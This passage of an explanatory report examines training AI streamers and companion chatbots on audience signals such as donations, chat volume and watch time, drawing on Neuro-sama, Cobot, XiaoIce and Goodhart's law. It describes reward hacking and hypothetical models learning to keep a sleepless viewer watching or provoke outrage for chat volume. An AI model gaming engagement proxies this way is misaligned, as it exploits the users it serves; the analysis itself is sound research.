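# Training AI Entertainers and Companions on Live Audience Reward Signals

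## AI streamers, companion apps and how a model learns from reward

An AI streamer is a character who performs live on a video platform, with a language model producing everything the character says. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. Viewers can write in a public chat and send money. A companion app offers private chats with the same kind of model, which the company sells as a friend, romantic partner or role-play character, and rarely as a work tool. Both products constantly record people's responses, such as donations, chat messages, minutes watched and return visits. Any such recorded response is called an audience signal.

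AI developers can already use scores to change a model's behaviour, and audience signals are scores that are easy to collect by the million. A model trained on them might just get funnier. It might also learn to keep people from logging off when they should (dependency), to raise the stakes because last week's show no longer gets a reaction (escalation), or to make viewers angry because angry viewers type more (outrage). Researchers have tested parts of this worry on chatbots with real users and other parts only on simulated users, and a fair amount of it is based on analogy with human streamers and social media feeds.

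### Neuro-sama

The best-known AI streamer is Neuro-sama, an anime girl on the Twitch channel of Vedal, a pseudonymous British programmer. Vedal built the first version in 2018 as a bot that played the rhythm game osu!, with no voice or face. On 19 December 2022 he relaunched it as an AI VTuber, with a language model, a synthetic voice and an animated avatar. VTubers are streamers, normally human, who perform through an avatar.

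On stream, the loop runs roughly as follows. Viewers type into the chat, and the system answers some messages and ignores the rest. "She picks what to respond to within a limited window," Vedal explained in Kotaku's *AI-Controlled VTuber Streams Games On Twitch, Denies Holocaust* (2023). Viewers can also pay to have a message highlighted, and a paid message can change the topic. The language model writes a reply, and filters replace any line that fails their check with the word "filtered". A text-to-speech program reads the result aloud while captions appear and the avatar moves. Human moderators watch both the chat and the character. The chat's reaction then becomes the next input. Vedal thinks this loop is most of the appeal, and in VICE's *This Virtual Twitch Streamer is Controlled Entirely By AI* he doubted that she would be as successful without it. According to *My Favorite Streamer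 is an LLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a survey of 334 fans and logs of the streams, fans pay largely to influence this loop.

Vedal has started a subathon every 19 December since 2023. A subathon is a continuous stream with a countdown clock that each paid subscription extends. The channel has broken Hype Train records during these subathons. A Hype Train is a Twitch event that begins when a channel suddenly receives an unusual number of subscriptions and "bits", the tokens that viewers buy to cheer. Iyer (2025), in *Vedal's AI VTuber Neuro-sama shatters Twitch Hype Train record again during latest*, explains that viewers have five minutes to fill a level, that filling it restarts the five minutes, and that each level costs more than the one before.

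| Date | Hype Train level | Subscriptions | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | 111 | 84,904 | 1,201,225 |
| 23 December 2025 | 123 | 118,989 | 1,000,073 |
| 5 January 2026 | 126 | 126,273 | 1,194,921 |

The previous record, level 106, belonged to a human streamer, Pirate Software. The results in the table depended partly on promotions and other people, so they don't measure how well the language model talks. According to PCGamesN's *With Valorant's help, this AI VTuber just beat a massive Twitch world*, a promotion for the video game Valorant supplied more than 18,000 subscriptions during the first train, while Anny, the illustrator who designed the avatar, cheered viewers on. Vedal was absent for the third, and a human VTuber named Camila kept it going by promising, among other things, to commission a new avatar. Her efforts, rather than the model's replies, brought in that evening's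 money.

In January 2026 the channel also had more active subscribers than any other on Twitch. Tubefilter's *It's happening* (2026) reports over 160,000 after the third train, against about 74,000 for the human streamer Jynxzi. The 160,000 figure is probably too low, since Net Influencer's *AI-Generated Streamer Neuro-sama Becomes Twitch's Most-Subscribed Channel* (2026) gives over 162,000 for 2 January, three days before the train began, and the channel later peaked at 343,215. Guinness World Records' *Most subscribers on a Twitch channel* lists the all-time record as 1,095,265, set by the human streamer Kai Cenat on 30 September 2025.

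Neuro-sama took one programmer years of work, but newer AI streamers may not need that. In September 2026, the human streamer N3on announced an endless AI stream of himself and named OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the model behind it. *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself* (Ocho, 2026) reports that he then told angry viewers the stream was not AI, so it is unclear what he launched.

### Companion apps

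A companion app lets the user pick a character or design one with its own name and personality, then talk to it, usually by text and sometimes by voice. Replika gives each user one companion that persists from day to day, while Character.AI offers a large library of characters written by other users. Many of these apps store facts about the user, so the character can later ask how an interview went.

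Most companion apps offer basic chat for free and sell a subscription that adds better memory, voice calls, faster replies and, in some apps, romantic or sexual role-play. Some also show advertisements or sell virtual goods. The business model affects which audience signal a company cares about. Every extra minute of use can bring in advertising revenue, but a subscriber pays the same whether they chat for ten minutes a day or five hours, and the five hours cost the company more in computing. A subscription business needs people to come back and renew, so the natural number to watch is retention, the share of users still active a given number of days after they first came.

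AI streamers and companion apps also differ in who sees or hears their answers. *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot* (Hu and Freeman, 2026) contrasts AI streamers, which improvise in front of a crowd, with social chatbots such as Replika, which mostly talk with one person in private. A streamer gives the same answer to thousands of people at once, including moderators, while a companion can give each user a different answer that usually nobody else reads.

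### How a language model learns from reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, given the text so far. It produces a reply by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a policy, which is a rule that maps a situation (here, the conversation so far) to what the system says. Training on reward adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute those probabilities, so that replies that scored well become more likely and replies that scored badly become less likely.

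Somebody has to supply the scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI used for ChatGPT, a company pays raters to read two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Raters are too slow and expensive to judge every reply that training requires, so the developers use their choices to train a reward model. This is a second model, which takes in a conversation and a reply and puts out a single number, r. The usual formula ties the gap between two scores to the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

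P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a viewer types at two in the morning that they have an exam at nine and can't sleep. The AI streamer could tell them to go to bed because the recording will still be there tomorrow, or to stay because chat is more fun with them in it. A reward model trained on raters' choices might score the bedtime reply 1.6 and the staying reply 0.5 (these numbers are invented). For that gap of 1.1, the formula gives a 75% chance that a rater prefers the bedtime reply.

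Now change only the labels. Instead of raters' choices, the developers train the reward model on how many minutes people went on watching after each reply. The two scores could easily swap, with 1.6 for staying and 0.5 for bed. Everything downstream works exactly as it did before. (One thing does get harder. A rater sees both replies side by side, whereas a live audience only ever hears one, so the reward model has to estimate from many different evenings what the other reply would have brought in.)

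The simplest way to use these scores does not change the language model's weights. In best-of-N selection, the system draws N candidate replies and sends the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose the language model produces the bedtime reply nine times in ten and the staying reply once in ten, and the staying reply gets the higher watch-time score. With four candidates, the viewer gets the staying reply 34% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the four is of that kind. With sixteen candidates, the chance is 81%.

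Reinforcement learning proper does change the weights. The model generates replies, the reward model scores them, an algorithm nudges the weights toward the high scorers, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, so that training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where x is the conversation, y the reply, π(y|x) the probability that the model in training gives to that reply, and π₀(y|x) the probability that the starting model gave it. The number β sets how heavily drift counts. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form: it gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), which is the old probability times a bonus that grows with the score.

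For the sleepless viewer, training with β = 1 raises the probability of the staying reply from 10% to 25%. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.25, it rises to 90%. The penalty limits how far the reward can move the model, but doesn't determine the direction. It measures distance from the starting model rather than harm, so if that model already has a mild habit of asking people to stay, the penalty does little to stop training from making that habit strong.

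Developers use the penalty mainly to limit reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way that does not serve its purpose. A reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. If training pushes the policy far enough, it can produce strange replies, such as flattery or empty padding, that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. More and better data helps reduce these errors.

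It does not help when the reward model is right. Imagine one that predicts minutes watched perfectly, in the hands of a developer who wanted viewers to have a good time and chose minutes as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. Here the staying reply really does bring in more minutes, and better data only makes the policy more accurate at getting them. (Whether to call this hacking depends on whose purpose one has in mind. If the company only ever wanted minutes, it got what it asked for, and the viewer still sat the exam on no sleep.)

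### Three routes from the audience to the model

People say loosely that an audience "trains" an AI streamer, and the phrase covers three different processes.

The most immediate way an audience influences an AI streamer is through the chat, which the model reads. A viewer's joke becomes part of the text that the model is continuing, and the next line plays on it. The weights don't change, and the influence fades once the joke drops out of that text or any memory the developer has added. This can cause plenty of trouble even without a reward signal. In December 2022 someone in chat asked Neuro-sama about the Holocaust, and she answered, "I'm not sure if I believe it." Vedal told Kotaku that such remarks came from attempts to be witty about whatever chat had said. In January 2023 Twitch banned the channel for two weeks for "hateful conduct", and most observers blamed remarks like that one.

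Audience response also reaches the developer, who then decides what to build. Vedal told VICE in the channel's first weeks that he usually made improvements before going live each day. He cut the streams from nine hours to two or three, partly to keep them from getting boring. A fan quoted by Tubefilter recalled that Vedal had to remove a metal-pipe sound effect because the character would spam it. Companies respond to their users on a larger scale when they randomly assign them to two versions of a chatbot and keep the version with higher retention. A person still makes the choice, but often from a chart that shows retention rising without showing why. A company that repeats this often enough is selecting for whatever retains users, even if it never trains a model on the retention figures.

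The remaining route is reward, in the sense used in the previous section. An automatic process turns the audience's behaviour into a score and uses it to adjust the model's weights or, in best-of-N selection, to pick the reply. No person reviews and approves the reply that gets users to stay. Meta and the companion app Chai have both published experiments that used their own users' behaviour in roughly this way.

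### What is public about Neuro-sama's training

Neuro-sama exhibits the first two processes, the live reading of chat and the developer's adjustments. Whether she exhibits the third depends on how she is trained, and Vedal has said little about that. The closest to a first-hand account is his 2023 interview with Kotaku, in which he confirmed that the system relies on a large language model trained on a large amount of internet text. He said he curated its learning data by hand to reduce "negative biases", but would not go into further detail. He has also declined on stream to explain how the speech model works. The channel's own description, reproduced by Net Influencer, lists the programming tools (C#, Unity and Python) but doesn't mention training. TechRadar's *Twitch's most subscribed streamer is not human* adds that the system is an independent build rather than an off-the-shelf ChatGPT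 or Gemini chatbot, though Vedal could still have started from someone else's published model.

The claim that comes closest to audience training is from Jessa Lingel, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania who studied 15 months of the streams with Wanyan Wu. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *What Makes an AI Livestreamer Seem Real?* she says that Neuro-sama's exchanges with chat "become part of her learning dataset". Read literally, this means that chat logs go into the model's training data, but it does not show that donations are a reward. A model trained on a transcript learns to produce similar text, and a line that earned a thousand subscriptions has no more influence on training than the line before it unless somebody attaches a score. Lingel was also describing the system from outside, and by "learning dataset" she may have meant a memory store that the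 system searches during a stream, in which case the model's weights never change.

None of these accounts mentions donations, subscriptions or viewing figures as a training reward, so there is no good reason to treat Neuro-sama as a case of reward training. Audience reactions could still influence training indirectly, if the hand curation favours moments that chat enjoyed. A developer who curated this way would be doing a slow, manual version of best-of-N selection and training the model on the results, with his own judgement in place of a reward model. Vedal told Kotaku that he curated against bias, but did not mention selecting replies that the audience liked.

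## What donations, chat volume and watch time measure

To train an AI streamer on audience response, a developer would first have to choose what to measure. The obvious candidates are donations, chat messages and minutes watched. These come from different people at different moments, and a performance that scores higher than another on one measure can score lower on a different one.

### Donations

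Most viewers never donate. *Who Reaps All the Superchats?* (Zhao, Diep and colleagues, 2025) covers the public chat from more than a million hours of YouTube streams by 1,923 VTubers. Of the 6.75 million people who had written at least one message, 7.96% had ever sent a Superchat, YouTube's name for a paid message that stays highlighted. The share among all viewers is probably lower, since people who never write don't appear in the data.

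Payers also differ greatly in how much they give. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every payer gives the same total and approaches 1 if one person gives nearly everything. For most of the VTubers it was around 0.6 or higher, and on channels with many payers it levelled off between 0.8 and 0.9. Most single payments were $1 to $10, but loyal viewers and channel members gave larger totals because they paid far more often. *Monetizing Propaganda* (2021), which covers far-right streamers on the site DLive, likewise traces most donations to a group of "mega-donors". A model trained to maximize payments would therefore learn mostly what a few regulars like, and those regulars would become worth targeting.

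The timing of donations is also hard to interpret. In a sample of 100 streams, Zhao and colleagues found that Superchats come in bursts. Viewers send them as greetings at the start and end of a stream, to celebrate funny or touching moments, and to keep their comments on screen longer during arguments. Only the celebrations look much like applause for something the streamer just did.

Receiving a gift can also lead a viewer to give one. Twitch lets viewers buy subscriptions for others in the chat, and the platform usually picks the recipients at random. In *The Spread of Virtual Gifting in Live Streaming*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) used this random selection as a natural experiment on 8,068 streams. They compared recipients with people who had chatted within 15 minutes of the same gift but received nothing. Recipients were generally more likely to go on to buy gifts for others. Both groups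 had been watching the same performance, so the streamer's words can't explain the difference. Gifts from very frequent givers, however, made recipients less likely to give. Only 11,898 of the 956,328 users in the data, about 1.2%, gave a gift.

Viewers sometimes donate because a streamer is doing badly. *Live Multi-Streaming and Donation Recommendations via Coupled Donation-Response Tensor Factorization* (Lai, Tsai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of three viewers who donate to a player because he is losing and they want to encourage him. A policy trained with those donations as its reward would be rewarded for losing.

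Donations miss viewers who enjoyed the show but have no money to spare. They can also miss viewers who reward the streamer outside the platform. *You Watch, You Give, and You Engage* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 527 users of Chinese live-streaming platforms and found that 51% had done this, for instance by transferring money or mailing a present.

### Chat volume

Chat is free and arrives within seconds, so there are far more chat messages than paid ones. Ye and colleagues recorded 550,628 chat messages and 838 paid ones in 20.62 hours across eight of Neuro-sama's streams. That is more than seven ordinary messages a second, compared with one paid message every 89 seconds. This abundance makes chat attractive for training, because a model learns more easily from frequent feedback.

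Chat volume still reflects only a minority of the audience, because most people on Twitch watch without writing. Some of those who do write aren't really part of the audience. In Kim and colleagues' data, moderators made up 3.5% of users and wrote 13% of the messages. Another 6% came from 717 bots, which post reminders and thank donors automatically. A developer who rewarded the character for the number of messages would partly be rewarding it for messages from bots.

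A larger problem is that counting messages discards their content. "I believe in you", an insult, a question and "lol" each add one to the count. Angry viewers type a lot, so a character who infuriates them can score as well as one who delights them. Emoji reactions keep more of this information, since a heart and an angry face are separate buttons. A developer could recover the tone of the chat by having a second model read it. Ye and colleagues did something similar, using GPT-4.1-mini to sort messages into categories such as affection, genuine hostility and questions. Its labels agreed well with a human coder's (kappa 0.80 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

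Even friendly excitement doesn't necessarily mean that the model did something well. *Even More Kawaii than Real-Person-Driven VTubers?* (Wei, He and Tyson, 2025) analysed 108,000 Reddit posts and 136,000 YouTube comments about Neuro-sama, and found that viewers treat her randomness as an endearing personality trait rather than a fault. That may be fine for a comedy act, but it means that a model trained on chat volume could learn to malfunction because doing so draws more messages.

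A model trained on chat volume could also ask for messages. *DLIOS* (Wen, Seok and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI host for music streams on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Toward the end of each song, the host asks the audience an open question. The designers wrote this rule by hand to draw comments, but training on chat volume would reward the same behavior, so a model could learn it without being given the rule.

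### Watch time

Watch time is the most representative of the three signals because it comes from every viewer, including the majority who stay silent, and takes no effort to give. Each minute registers as it passes, but a viewer's total is unknown until they leave, which may take a while. The Chinese users whom Lu and colleagues surveyed watched a single stream for 62 minutes on average.

Watch time measures how long a viewer stays, whatever the reason. In the same survey, 69% said they watched to relax, others watched to pass the time, and some interviewees watched because they were lonely and wanted company. A viewer who falls asleep with the stream running also adds watch time, at least until the platform detects this. If the student with the exam at nine stays until four, her watch time rises by two hours, whether she was having a wonderful night or kept meaning to close the laptop and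 didn't. People also leave for reasons unrelated to the show, such as going to eat dinner.

### Which line earned the gift?

Training raises or lowers the probability of particular lines, so all three signals have to be matched to particular lines. Suppose an AI streamer speaks every ten seconds and a viewer sends $10. The last hundred lines cover about 17 minutes, and the donation could be for the most recent line, the song before it, or a joke from 15 minutes earlier that the viewer has only now had time to reward. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

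A common approach is to give recent lines more credit. Each line gets a fixed fraction, γ, of the credit given to the next line. If γ is 0.9 and the $10 is shared out over the hundred lines, the last line gets $1.00 and a joke twenty lines earlier gets 12 cents. If γ is 0.99, they get 16 cents and 13 cents. The developer chooses γ, and neither setting uses evidence about what the viewer was reacting to.

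Many evenings of data will fix part of this. An irrelevant remark comes before a gift on some nights and not on others, so its credit averages out. Averaging doesn't remove errors that are the same every night. For example, viewers send gifts as a way of saying goodbye, so farewells reliably occur close to gifts. A policy trained on the raw record could learn that announcing the end of the show brings in gifts, and it might then do so several times an evening.

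The clean way to measure a line's effect is to have the system choose at random between two lines in similar situations and compare what follows. But gifts are rare and very unequal. A single $500 gift outweighs four hundred $1 gifts, so it takes many trials for the comparison to reflect the lines rather than the luck of who was watching. Companion apps don't have a crowd, but they have a similar problem over days. If a user comes back on Tuesday, the reason might be any of Monday's replies or something unrelated to them.

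### What Neuro-sama's fans pay for

Ye and colleagues argue that Neuro-sama's fans donate mostly to steer the show, rather than to reward a good moment.

Their best evidence comes from the stream logs. They had another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, watch the 30 seconds before and after each of the 838 paid messages from Neuro-sama's streams and 560 from the streams of two human VTubers, Filian and Camila. The model labelled a message "proactive" if the viewer was trying to take the show in a new direction and "reactive" if the viewer was commenting on something that had already happened. One researcher checked 50 labels by hand and agreed with all of them. For Neuro-sama, 85% of paid messages were proactive, while more than half of those for the human VTubers were reactive. In one example, Neuro-sama was talking about her memory when a viewer paid 500 bits, roughly $5, to ask what she remembered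 about them. She then began a new segment, asking for viewers' birthdays and "remembering" them.

In the fan survey, however, 81% of those who had paid said they did it to express affection for Neuro-sama, and 77% to support Vedal and his work. These answers can be consistent with the logs, since a person can ask a question because they are fond of her. But they make it hard to say that payment is not a reward. The 12 interviews don't settle why fans pay, because they dealt mainly with unpredictability, emotion and the lack of a human performer. One fan, though, said the appeal was in how viewers draw out interesting answers with their questions, which fits the steering account.

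The researchers deliberately excluded special events from the logs, but fans in the survey mostly reported paying on special occasions (68%). The 85% therefore describes ordinary chat streams, and payments during a birthday stream may follow a different pattern. The survey respondents were also a devoted group, recruited largely through fan communities. More than half watched almost daily, and 42% had paid at some point, whereas 1.59% of the people who chatted in the logs sent a paid message.

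Lu and colleagues found a similar mixture among people who watch human streamers in China. In their survey, 66% had sent paid gifts, commonly because they liked the content or the streamer, or wanted to give support or a reward. One interviewee sometimes sent gifts as a special way of saying hello, and had once paid to get a favourite song. Another pointed out that a paid message stays visible for longer when more than 10,000 people are commenting at once. A third had largely stopped giving, because a gift of 50 yuan gets no extra attention after somebody else has sent 1,000. The study used viewers' own accounts rather than logs, and on that evidence the Chinese viewers and Neuro-sama's fans sound much alike. The case that AI streamers are different rests on comparing one AI character, Neuro-sama, with two human streamers, Filian and Camila.

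Still, if even half of the paid messages are requests, a developer can't assume that each payment shows approval of what the character has just said. A viewer who pays $5 to make a request expects the answer to be worth it, which shows approval of the character in general. The $5 stays in the record even if the answer is dull. Because the viewer pays before the character answers, a training system that credits earlier lines would reward whatever prompted the request. It would teach the character to make remarks that people will pay to follow up, and the quality of its answers would matter only insofar as it affected the next payment.

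### Two acts compared

Suppose an AI streamer performs two acts for the same 1,000 viewers, with these results (all of the numbers are invented):

| | Act A | Act B |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts | 50 of $2 | 3 of $100 |
| Total money | $100 | $300 |
| Chat messages | 150 | 400, mostly angry |
| Viewer-minutes | 10,000 | 7,000 |

Act B brings in more donation money and more chat messages. Act A has the longer watch time, an average of ten minutes per viewer compared with seven for Act B. Training on donations or chat volume therefore makes acts like B more common, while training on watch time favors acts like A.

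B's lead in donations depends on three people. If two of them had not donated, the acts would have tied at $100. The lead also depends on adding up dollars, because A wins by 50 to 3 if the developer counts gifts instead. B's lead in chat also depends on how the developer counts messages. Suppose 300 of B's messages are angry and all of A's are friendly. If the developer subtracts angry messages from friendly ones, A scores 150 and B scores −200.

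To combine the signals, someone has to decide how much each one is worth. B is ahead by $200 and 250 messages, and A is ahead by 3,000 minutes. If the developer values a message at 10 cents, B's lead is worth $225, and A wins only if a viewer-minute is worth more than 7.5 cents. The table doesn't show what a minute was worth to the person who spent it. It doesn't even show that A was the better act, since people may have stayed because they were enjoying themselves or because the character kept promising a surprise that never came.

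### Does behaviour reveal what people want?

Anyone who trains on these signals relies on an argument that economists call revealed preference. Spelled out for an audience, it goes something like this:

1. People choose between the things on offer according to what they want.
2. The want behind the choice is one that they would stand by on reflection.
3. The signal records their choices accurately.
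4. Adding up the signal gives each person's wants a fair weight.
5. So when the signal goes up, the audience is getting more of what it wants.

Treating donations, chat volume and watch time as records of what viewers choose has advantages. The alternative is often that a developer decides what is good for people, and developers can be wrong or condescending about it. Viewers also have to give up time or money, which is harder to fake than an opinion. But bots and sleeping viewers can raise the totals without choosing anything, and adding up donations gives more weight to people who can spend more.

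The claim that people would stand by their choices faces a deeper objection, which would hold even if the records were perfect and everyone had the same amount of money. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces it with the example of a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of crisps after a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, but would eat the refill anyway.

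Their model splits a user into two selves. One is thoughtful and looks ahead, and the other impulsively reaches for the next item. While the thoughtful self is still interested, each item is worth v to it on average, and the time it takes could have gone to something else worth W. After each item, its interest continues with probability q. Once the interest has gone, the user would like to leave, but with probability p each item is "moreish" enough that the impulsive self carries on to the next one. The expected length of a session is

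1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

where the first term counts the items the user wanted and the second counts the extra ones. The user's expected net benefit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The thoughtful self can foresee all this, and if the benefit would be negative, it doesn't visit at all.

With W = 1 and q = 0.8, the user wants five items on average. The table shows what happens as the content gets more moreish, first with the value per item fixed at 3, and then in a more favorable case where more moreish content is also better, with a value of 3 + 2p per item.

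| Moreishness p | Session length if the user visits | Benefit with v = 3 | Benefit with v = 3 + 2p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 24 | user stays away | 0.5 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in both cases, the moreishness that maximises session length leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero. The platform lengthens the session until the visit is only just worth making. If it went any further, the user would quit altogether. The platform in this model wants its users to be happy, but it wrongly treats longer sessions as evidence that they are.

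Session length alone doesn't show how much the user benefits. With v = 3, a ten-item session has a benefit of 20 if the content really holds the user's interest (q = 0.9, p = 0), but only 5 if q = 0.8 and p = 5/6.

Engagement can still be a good target. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising it gives users nearly the best result available if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has about the same value. When the most engaging content isn't the best for users, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold users' interest for longer while being worth less per item, as with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

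The model assumes that users predict their own behaviour correctly on average, that content doesn't adapt to them during a session, although a chatbot's replies do, and that past use never makes the next visit harder to refuse. Relaxing these assumptions would probably make the outcome worse for the user. A stronger objection from a defender of revealed preference is that the model treats the thoughtful self as the real one. The benefit formula excludes the impulsive self's enjoyment, but someone who has a lovely evening and complains about it the next morning might be wrong to complain. That seems right for some evenings, but the defender needs it to be right nearly always, and many people who sincerely want to stop at one episode set rules for themselves and break them.

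The model suggests that a company can learn only a little more from return visits than from minutes watched. Return visits are more informative because the thoughtful self decides whether to visit, but they show only that the person expects a net benefit of zero or more, and a platform that maximises engagement leaves them with zero.

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

In 2012 YouTube replaced one proxy, clicks, with another, watch time. Until then its recommendations had favoured videos that people clicked on, so creators used thumbnails and titles that attracted clicks, whatever the video contained. In one of the company's examples, a viewer looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on what appears to be the footage and gets a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The viewer then tries the next suggestion, so each disappointing video leads to another click.

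In 2012 YouTube announced that it would suggest videos that increased the time people spent watching. It stated the revealed-preference premise: "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier." It then made the same change to YouTube search. YouTube later reported that views fell by 20% immediately, so views and watch time had been favouring different videos. The company accepted the loss because it thought viewers were getting more value.

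Watch time was probably the better proxy, since a misleading thumbnail can get people to click but not to watch for twenty minutes. The early evidence of success was weak, though, because YouTube pointed to longer viewing, which it had started optimising for. In response to the change, some creators made their videos shorter so that people would watch a larger share of them, and others padded theirs out. YouTube told both groups that this would not help, because it was optimising for how much a video added to the whole viewing session, including what people watched afterwards.

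The later post says that "not all watchtime is equal". In it, someone who had worked on the recommendation system for over a decade admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. By then YouTube had added satisfaction surveys to find out which watch time people valued.

### Why harder optimisation can lower the true goal

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Clicks on YouTube are a standard example. They were decent evidence of interest before people tried to maximize them.

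The law could just mean that a proxy becomes uninformative. The more worrying possibility is that increasing the proxy makes results on the true goal worse, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term "over-optimisation" only for this second case. The kinder case in the table above shows how it can happen. At first, the changes that lengthen a session also improve the content, and the user benefits from both. Once those improvements run out, the remaining changes lengthen the session mainly by making it hard to leave, and a system still being optimised for session length will use them. In the same way, an AI streamer could first learn to be funnier and then learn to use cliffhangers to keep viewers from leaving.

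Gao and colleagues measured a curve of this shape in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and treated its score as the true score. They then trained a second reward model to imitate it and optimised a language model against the imitation. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. They measured this distance as the average of log(π/π₀), which the drift penalty holds down. Before the decline, the gold score grew roughly with the square root of the distance, so quadrupling the distance only about doubled the gain. Later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

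The gold score is synthetic, and no audience took part. The experiment also measures only the harm from a reward model's errors about its own target, not the further gap between minutes watched and what viewers would endorse.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a proof that, for any true reward, no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed against hacking. A decent proxy may still do well under mild optimisation, but it is difficult to know when to stop. Suppose longer sessions help the user at first, and a developer who can see only session length watches it climb from 5 to 6, 9, 14 and 24. The user's benefit peaks somewhere between 6 and 9, but the developer can't tell that from session length alone.

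## Systems already trained on the behaviour of their users

In 2000, researchers let regulars in an online chat world reward and punish a bot, and trained it on that feedback. Companies have since done much the same with millions of people, whose ordinary use of a product supplies the training data. In live tests at Chai and Meta, the choice of training signal changed a chatbot's results. OpenAI released a model trained partly on user approval and withdrew it within days.

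### Cobot

LambdaMOO is a text-only virtual world that opened in 1990. Its users move between rooms, talk, and type verbs such as "hug" to act on one another. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a software agent placed in one of LambdaMOO's busiest rooms and trained on the reactions of the people there. Every few minutes, Cobot picked one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic (in four versions), start a word game known as a roll call (in two versions), comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two people to each other.

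Anyone could respond by typing "reward" or "punish", and a hug or a spank counted as a weaker form of the same thing. The algorithm credited whatever came in before the next action to the current one, and passed some of it back to earlier actions. This was a crude answer to the credit-assignment problem, but it was workable because Cobot acted so rarely. (Some people also rewarded Cobot for its ordinary replies, which the training didn't cover, and this added noise.)

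Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every twenty actions, from 254 people. Most of them gave 20 or fewer, but one, whom the researchers call User M, gave 594, nearly a fifth of the total.

The researchers had expected a few people to do most of the training, so they gave each user a separate policy and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room. User M's policy chose a roll call 99% of the time. Cobot started far more roll calls when M came in, and went back to a more even mix when M left. A single policy trained on the sum of everyone's rewards, such as total donations, has no such protection against its most generous users.

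Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, even though it was learning what its most active trainers liked. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. People get bored, so a feature they enjoy at first may later irritate them. Satisfied people also stop responding. User M and another dedicated trainer both gave less feedback as Cobot got better at pleasing them. A developer who watched only the average reward would have concluded that Cobot was getting worse. An algorithm that maximises the average could replace behaviour that people are content with but no longer reward with something new that gets a reaction.

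### Robot comedians

The roboticist Heather Knight built a two-foot robot stand-up comedian named Data. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Data decided what to say next by measuring the audience's response to a joke, including the noise of laughter and applause and the red or green cards that spectators held up. It used these measurements to learn during the show which kinds of joke the audience liked. A robot can also respond to an audience without learning. Jon the Robot, the subject of Oregon State University's *Naomi Fitter and Jon the Robot*, has one follow-up line for when a joke gets a big laugh and another for when it doesn't.

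*How to Shape the Humor of a Robot* (Weber, Ritschel and colleagues, 2018) reports a controlled test with 24 students. A robot told jokes, pulled faces and made noises for one student at a time, while software used a webcam and a microphone to estimate the probability that the student was smiling and the probability that they were laughing. The reward was the average of the two estimates from the punchline onward. Each student had two sessions of 25 acts, one in which the robot learned from the reward and one in which it chose at random. Half of the students had the learning session first.

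In the first session, the learning robot drew clearly more smiles and laughter than the random one, although each group had only twelve people. Over both sessions, the two versions did about equally well. Students who started with the learning robot stayed amused when they switched to the random one, while those who started with the random robot did not become more amused after switching. The learning robot was also repetitive, using one category of act seven or more times in 88% of cases, compared with 17% for the random robot. Weber and colleagues suspect this is why students sometimes rated the random robot funnier. The reward counted smiles during each act separately, so it did not account for variety across the show.

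### XiaoIce

Microsoft released XiaoIce, a chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old woman, in China in 2014. By 2018 it had more than 100 million users. Its designers judged it by conversation turns per session, the average number of exchanges before the user stops. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) states that they optimised XiaoIce for this number.

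The designers knew that the number of turns in a conversation could be misleading. A bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can add a turn, while a useful skill can shorten the conversation by answering the user quickly. They therefore averaged the count over one to six months. This discourages evasive replies if users tire of them and start having shorter conversations, but it doesn't help with users who keep talking for six months because they find it hard to stop.

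*From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) reports that the average session with XiaoIce lasted 23 turns. The longest in China ran to 7,151 turns over 29 and a half hours, or about one turn every 15 seconds, and the user apparently went without a night's sleep. The paper presents such sessions as evidence of XiaoIce's value to its users in their daily lives, which is the revealed-preference argument again.

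### Chai's labels

Chai is a companion app with chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company behind Chai used conversations on the app to choose better replies. The chatbots ran on GPT-J, an open model that was small even in 2023. The company had trained GPT-J further on novels, because ordinary dialogue data made it dull.

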